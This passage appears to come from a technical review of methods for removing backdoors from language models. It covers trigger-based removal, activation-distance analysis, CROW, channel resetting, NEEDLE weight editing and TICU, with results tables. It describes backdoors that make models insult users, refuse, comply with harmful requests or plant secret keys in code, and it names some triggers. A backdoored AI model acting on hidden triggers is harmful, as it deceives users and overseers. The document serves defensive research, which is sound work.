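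Gaperon already had French and German backdoors from its original pre-training, so the researchers planted only the other six in that model. They then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 more training steps and measured how well all eight triggers still worked.

### What 84 million clean tokens can show

In Llama 3.1 8B, a control run on the same kind of web text without any triggers left the ASRs unchanged. Ordinary forgetting therefore does not explain the removals described below, which took the same number of steps.

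The control is too short to show whether clean text would eventually remove the backdoors. It processed about 84 million tokens (20 × 1,024 × 4,096), which is 4% of the shorter clean run on Pythia. Its 20 steps are an even tighter limit, because at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ Adam could move a weight by at most about 0.0006, a twentieth of the maximum in that Pythia run. GPT-Neo's backdoor took about 500 steps to remove.

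The choice of text also helped the backdoors survive. About 92% of the passages used to plant them in Llama and Qwen were ordinary pages from FineWeb-Edu, so the models learned the backdoors while still predicting such pages well. Further training on pages from the same collection therefore had little error to correct. BadPre probably survived training on clean text in BERT for a similar reason.

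### Training with the trigger present

To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues inserted its trigger into 1% of the passages but kept the original continuation. For example, the passage continued in English after the trigger "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Training the model on about 205 such passages over 20 steps was enough to suppress the targeted backdoor.

The method is fast because it makes the backdoor raise the training loss. For next-word prediction, the gradient on the score of the correct word is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the trigger makes the model predict French and give the correct English word a probability of only 0.01, the gradient is −0.99, close to its largest possible size. The backdoor causes no such error on a page without a trigger.

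A defender who knows the trigger can therefore remove the backdoor with little effort. Removing one backdoor sometimes also disabled others whose triggers never appeared in the removal data, which is the more useful result for a platform.

### Which removals carried over

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact. Most of these effects worked in both directions. For example, removing the French backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones.

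Fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception in every model, because removing a backdoor from another class left their average ASR near 100%. Removing them did have some effect on other classes. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change of style or language. If so, a defender cannot assume that removing an easy backdoor will disable one that outputs an exact string, such as a malicious command.

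In Gaperon 8B, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had planted later, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the language ones. Removing a backdoor can therefore weaken others planted at a different training stage, and a backdoor from pre-training is not necessarily hard to remove once the training data contain a suitable trigger. The two language backdoors may share components that the model needs anyway. An earlier study that Bouger and colleagues cite found that Gaperon's triggers activate many of the attention heads that normally control the output language.

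### How similar two removals are inside the model

To explain why some removals carried over, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that different removals make inside the model. For each attention head and feed-forward layer ℓ, they measured how far its output moved between the backdoored model and the treated one, on texts ending in the trigger for backdoor b. Averaging over the texts gives one number per component, d(ℓ). The distance between removing some other backdoor b′ and removing b itself is

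CASD(b′, b) = Σ_ℓ |d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|

CASD stands for Cross Activation Shift Distance. If removing b changes two components by 0.5 and 0.1, and removing b′ changes them by 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. At the start of training, before removing b′ has changed anything, the distance is 0.6.

As the distance shrank, the ASR stayed high and then dropped sharply at what looked like a threshold. For the French backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, successful removals ended at a distance below 300. In Gaperon, the threshold was higher for the two pre-training backdoors than for the later ones.

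The table gives Spearman rank correlations between distance and remaining ASR. A correlation of 1 means that distance and ASR rank the measurements in the same order. The paper's main text describes its correlations as means, but according to its appendix they are calculated from the pooled measurements for all backdoors. The last column is the plain average of the correlations in the appendix for individual backdoors.

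| Model | Pooled | Average over backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.875 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.929 (0.959 in the appendix) | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.945 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.904 | 0.89 |
| Gaperon 1B | 0.695 | 0.69 |
| Gaperon 8B | 0.721 | 0.69 |

The two smallest Llama and Qwen models had barely learned the letter-case backdoors, which explains part of the gap in their rows. The result also depends somewhat on the measure of movement. For Qwen3 8B, the pooled correlation is 0.904 using the angle between activations and 0.725 using straight-line distance.

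These correlations overstate how well the distance explains carry-over. Each run contributes many training steps and begins with a large distance and a working backdoor, so any run that succeeds will produce a correlation. The measure also records how far each component moved but not in which direction. A defender cannot use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires that backdoor's trigger.

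### Learning to ignore odd words

Each of the eight triggers consisted of three uncommon words in the middle of ordinary text. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have partly learned to ignore this pattern, in which case removal might not work on triggers of a different length, form or position.

They ran one small test with a different form of trigger, replacing the one for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the weak transfer to the choice of backdoors, since French and positive sentiment had not strongly affected each other before. A pair that had, such as French and lower case, would have been more informative.

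Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* that a backdoor can respond to odd strings in general. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a long random string. The model then complied with 33% of requests containing "BadMagic", a word not used in the poisoning, but with only 5% of requests containing neither the string nor the word. Training a model to ignore one strange word may therefore change how it responds to another, but leave its response to a trigger based on style unchanged.

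### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Carry-over could offer a defence against backdoors with unknown triggers. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then removes it in the hope that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. Bouger and colleagues proposed this but did not test it as a defence.

Iwahana and colleagues tested it on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The defender first trains the poisoned model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic" and to refuse requests without the word. The defender then trains the model to refuse 200 requests that contain "BadMagic". The table gives the ASR of the attacker's trigger in Llama 3.1 8B.

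| Attacker's trigger | Untreated | Fine-tuning on refusals without a trigger | Planting and removing "BadMagic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 | 57.58 | 1.01 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 87.88 | 7.07 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78 | 24.24 | 2.02 |

Learning to ignore odd words cannot explain the result for style. Before treatment, "BadMagic" made that model comply in only 9% of cases. Iwahana and colleagues found that different triggers moved the activations of the middle and later layers in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 between trigger types and 0.8 to 1.0 within a type. The triggers may share a mechanism that switches the model from refusing to complying, although similar outputs would also make the activation changes somewhat similar.

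The defender has to know what the attacker's backdoor does. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that produced an insult, removing it did not reliably remove an attacker's backdoor for harmful requests. They suggest planting several kinds of backdoor at once, though this takes more computation and is more likely to harm the model's abilities.

Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments of this kind on Qwen3-8B agents, which act through software tools. Planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors before any removal step. In other cases, the attacker's trigger still worked but produced the defender's chosen action, which they call rerouting. After they trained the agent to carry out the user's task despite the defender's trigger, the original backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. After they trained it to mention the trigger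 and decline the injected action, the ASR was below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

Attackers can make this harder by planting several backdoors. When an agent had two to four, the defender's planting step erased only about 36% of them. But across such groups, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others. *Backdoor Collapse* reports an average ASR of 4.41% for a similar method that plants known triggers and then trains the model to answer normally.

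The training used to plant backdoors can also reduce a model's general ability. When Bouger and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B for 50 steps to plant backdoors, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.7 to 70.0, and removing the backdoors did not restore it. They attribute the loss to further training on web text, not to the backdoors. That is plausible, since every later version of the model scored about the same, but they did not test it by training the original model on clean text alone.

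### Penalising abrupt changes between layers

CROW, a method from late 2024, uses neither triggers nor planted backdoors. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, observed that a trigger in Llama 2 made the internal vectors change unusually sharply from one layer to the next. Their method fine-tunes the model on clean examples while penalising such changes:

L = L_LM + α · L_cons

L_LM is the ordinary next-word loss. L_cons is the average, over all tokens t and pairs of neighbouring layers, of

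1 − cos(H_t^(l), H_t^(l−1))

where H_t^(l) is the vector for token t after layer l. The term is zero if every layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged. Before computing it, the method shifts the input vectors slightly in the direction that increases the inconsistency most, to imitate the disturbance from a trigger.

The theory is that a small disturbance grows as it passes through the layers. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 10%, it would become 21 times as large, while layers that preserved its size would leave it harmless. But the penalty measures consistency near 100 clean examples, and does not strictly limit how a layer responds to a trigger absent from those examples. The penalty also restrains useful changes between layers.

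Min, Pham and colleagues tested Llama 2 and CodeLlama with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. They planted the backdoors with 500 poisoned examples and cleaned each model in under four minutes. The table gives the average ASR over five attacks for two behaviours, insulting the user and refusing to answer. (The untreated figure for refusal in Llama 2 7B is recalculated from the individual attacks, because the printed average does not match them.)

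| Model and behaviour | Untreated | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, insult | 33.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 84.1 | 66.4 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, insult | 57.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 90.1 | 63.0 | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B, insult | 53.3 | 42.5 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 85.3 | 78.4 | 1.7 |

On average, CROW did much better than clean fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, but some attacks still worked. In Llama 2 13B, an attack that combined three triggers succeeded 25% of the time. CROW also reduced helpfulness. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten, Llama 2 7B with the insult backdoors averaged 3.77 after CROW and 5.27 after clean fine-tuning.

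A defender who does not know the attack would have trouble choosing the penalty's strength. Min, Pham and colleagues set α to 5.5 against insults and 11 against refusals, much as Zhu and colleagues changed RECIPE's training time for each attack. The shift in the input vectors matters less. Removing it raised the ASR of the simplest insult attack from 0.53% to 1.59% and the MT-Bench score from 3.80 to 4.15.

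Later tests of CROW gave much weaker results. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, and Iwahana and colleagues each compared it with a rival method of their own. Their average ASRs were as follows:

| Tested by | Model and backdoors | Untreated | Fine-tuning | CROW |
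|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim | Llama 2 7B, refusal | 82.0 | 82.7 | 51.4 |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests | 84.9 | 56.6 | 81.1 |
| Kim, Lampos and Drayson | Gemma 3 4B, six attacks | 99.5 | 69.3 | 5.0 |
| Kim, Lampos and Drayson | Qwen3 4B, six attacks | 99.1 | 65.4 | 63.3 |

The one good result, on Gemma, came with a 14.8% loss of capability and a rise of almost 20 percentage points in harmful answers. Training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Min, Pham and colleagues trained small LoRA weights at a learning rate of 10⁻³, while Li and Kim, who criticise earlier work for relying on very high rates, updated the whole model at 10⁻⁵. CROW may need large updates to work, and those updates may cause the damage to the model.

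### Finding the components that backdoors share

Li and Kim first tested which weights hold a backdoor in Llama 2 7B. Undoing the attacker's changes to the feed-forward layers removed the backdoor, but undoing the changes to the attention layers did not. They had to restore at least 12 consecutive feed-forward layers to remove it, so the model evidently stored the link between trigger and behaviour across many layers. This gives some support to RECIPE's choice of feed-forward weights in BERT, but also suggests that treating only a few layers would fail.

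Their method looks for weights that any backdoor would change. The defender makes six pairs of models from the suspicious one. Both members of a pair train on the same clean examples, and one also learns an artificial backdoor. Subtracting the weights of one from the other,

Δᵢ = θᵢ(backdoored) − θᵢ(clean)

cancels most of what the pair has in common, including any backdoor that the attacker planted. The method gives each feed-forward channel a high score if its weights changed a lot and in similar directions across the six pairs. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels, 3% of them in Llama 2 7B, and fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples.

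The method needs no trigger and no clean reference weights, but it assumes that the attacker's backdoor uses the same channels as the artificial backdoors. The table compares it with clean fine-tuning on 200 examples, first when the defender can change all the weights, then when the backdoor is in a LoRA adapter and the defender can change only the adapter. The figures are average ASRs over five attacks, and some of these averages are recalculated from the individual results.

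| Model and behaviour | Untreated | Fine-tuning, all weights | Their method, all weights | Fine-tuning, adapter | Their method, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, insult | 28.2 | 29.2 | 2.1 | 10.2 | 0.9 |
| 13B, insult | 52.4 | 52.2 | 3.2 | 25.5 | 3.5 |
| 7B, refusal | 82.0 | 82.7 | 6.7 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| 13B, refusal | 87.7 | 87.8 | 26.5 | 69.9 | 12.9 |

Fine-tuning all the weights on clean data had no effect on the backdoor, but this was very little training. Five epochs on 200 examples give at most 1,000 steps, and at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ Adam could move a weight by no more than 0.01. The comparison does show that the method's effect came from resetting the chosen channels rather than from the fine-tuning afterwards.

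The clearest failure was refusal in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the ASR was still 26.5% after treatment. In selecting channels, the size of the change mattered far more than its direction. In a test on one refusal attack, the ASR was 10.26% when channels were scored by size alone, 10.66% with the full score, and 77.04% with direction alone. The number of artificial backdoors also mattered. One pair left an ASR of 40.91%, while six left 10.66%, so a defender must run about a dozen fine-tuning jobs for each model.

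The method was less effective on newer models. In tests by Kim, Lampos and Drayson, it left an average ASR of 37.6% in Gemma 3 4B and 27.8% in Qwen3 4B, still well below the 65% to 69% left by clean fine-tuning.

Two related methods also use models that the defender trains. *Plato's Form* (2026) builds typical backdoor patterns from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses the suspect model's matching components. *Lethe* (2025) trains a model on a small amount of clean data and merges it with the backdoored model, a step similar to mixing in clean reference weights.

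### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

Kim, Lampos and Drayson propose NEEDLE, a method that involves no training. It assumes that a detector has already found the trigger. The defender runs the model with and without the trigger and takes the difference between the average activations as the backdoor direction b. The method then changes the matrices W through which the middle and later layers add their output to the model's internal vector, so that they add nothing along b.

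Simply deleting b made Gemma answer more harmful requests, because b overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse. NEEDLE therefore protects a set of four refusal directions, R. It takes the part of b that lies outside them, u = b − RRᵀb, and sets

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the new matrix W′ satisfies bᵀW′ = 0, so its output has no component along b. Since u is perpendicular to every refusal direction in R, RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the output along those directions stays the same. A further small correction offsets the effect of edits in earlier layers.

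NEEDLE cut the average attack success rate over six attacks from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma 3 4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3 4B, with a capability loss below 1% in both. Clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 69.3% in Gemma and 65.4% in Qwen.

It did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse, with an ASR of up to 15.5% in Qwen. These are difficult because the size of the edit is proportional to 1/‖u‖, and u is small when b lies almost entirely among the refusal directions. If 99% of b's squared length lies in R, the edit is ten times as large as it would be with no overlap.

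The same experiments tested overwrite fine-tuning, which *Simulate and Eliminate* proposed for known triggers. It inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give ordinary answers, much as Bouger and colleagues did with plain text. This almost completely removed the insult and refusal backdoors, but backdoors that insert a secret key into program code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The training prompts came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, while these backdoors acted on requests for code. The model apparently learned to ignore the trigger only in general conversation. Removal data may therefore need to include both the trigger and the situations in which the backdoor acts.

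### Making predictions independent of the trigger

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, address a problem with methods that only train a classifier away from the attacker's label. Lowering the score of that label raises the others, so the trigger may simply start producing a different wrong answer. Their method, TICU, trains the model to treat a text x and its triggered copy xᵗ alike:

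L = L_clean + λ₁·L_pred + λ₂·L_rep + λ₃·‖θ − θ_received‖²

L_clean is the loss on correctly labelled texts. L_pred measures the difference between the predictions for x and xᵗ, and L_rep measures the difference between their internal vectors. The last term pulls the weights towards their values in the poisoned model as received.

TICU assumes that the defender has the poisoned training data. A detector picks out suspicious examples, and the defender estimates the trigger from words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in them. A platform that receives only the model's weights cannot estimate the trigger this way.

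Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU on BERT, DistilBERT, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, using SST-2, HSOL and AG News. They compared it with three other unlearning methods and with a model retrained from scratch on clean data, but not with plain clean fine-tuning. In 30 of 45 settings, TICU's accuracy on triggered text was closer to the retrained model's than that of the best of the other unlearning methods.

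Its worst result was for Mistral on AG News with a trigger based on sentence structure. Accuracy on triggered text was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model. Mistral still gave the attacker's label to 69% of triggered texts from other classes.

Removing the pull towards the received weights made TICU worse. For Qwen2 on AG News with a word trigger, the share of texts given the attacker's label rose from 9.3% to 40.9%. This is surprising, since such a pull should help preserve a backdoor. In the two-weight model, adding a loss of (k/2)w₂² for any response to the trigger gives

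w₂ = λ/(k + λ)

With k = 1 and λ = 0.05, the backdoor weight falls from 1 to about 0.05, so a weak pull towards the received weights does little harm when another term in the loss directly opposes the backdoor. The formula does not explain why the pull would help, but Chapagain and colleagues think that the pull stabilises training and stops the trigger's effect from moving to another label. The result does not support anchoring to the received weights when the trigger is unknown and nothing else in the loss opposes the backdoor.

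### A weight-norm penalty on larger models

No published work appears to have tested RECIPE's combination of continued pre-training and a penalty on weight norms on a model with more than a billion parameters. TICU penalises weights in 7-billion-parameter models, but it pulls them towards their values in the received model and relies on labels and an estimated trigger. Bouger and colleagues' control run used continued pre-training without such a penalty.

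RECIPE's settings might not transfer directly. A feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or about 59 million, so the penalty's gradient for a typical weight is about 0.00013, a fifth of its value in BERT. The clean-text gradients also differ, so a defender would have to rebalance the penalty against the clean-text loss.

A test would also need more than 20 steps. At Bouger and colleagues' learning rate, Adam would take about 670 steps to bring a weight of 0.02 to zero. With their batch size, that would require 2.8 billion tokens, but batches of 32 texts with 512 tokens each would need only about 11 million. Many research groups could therefore afford the experiment.
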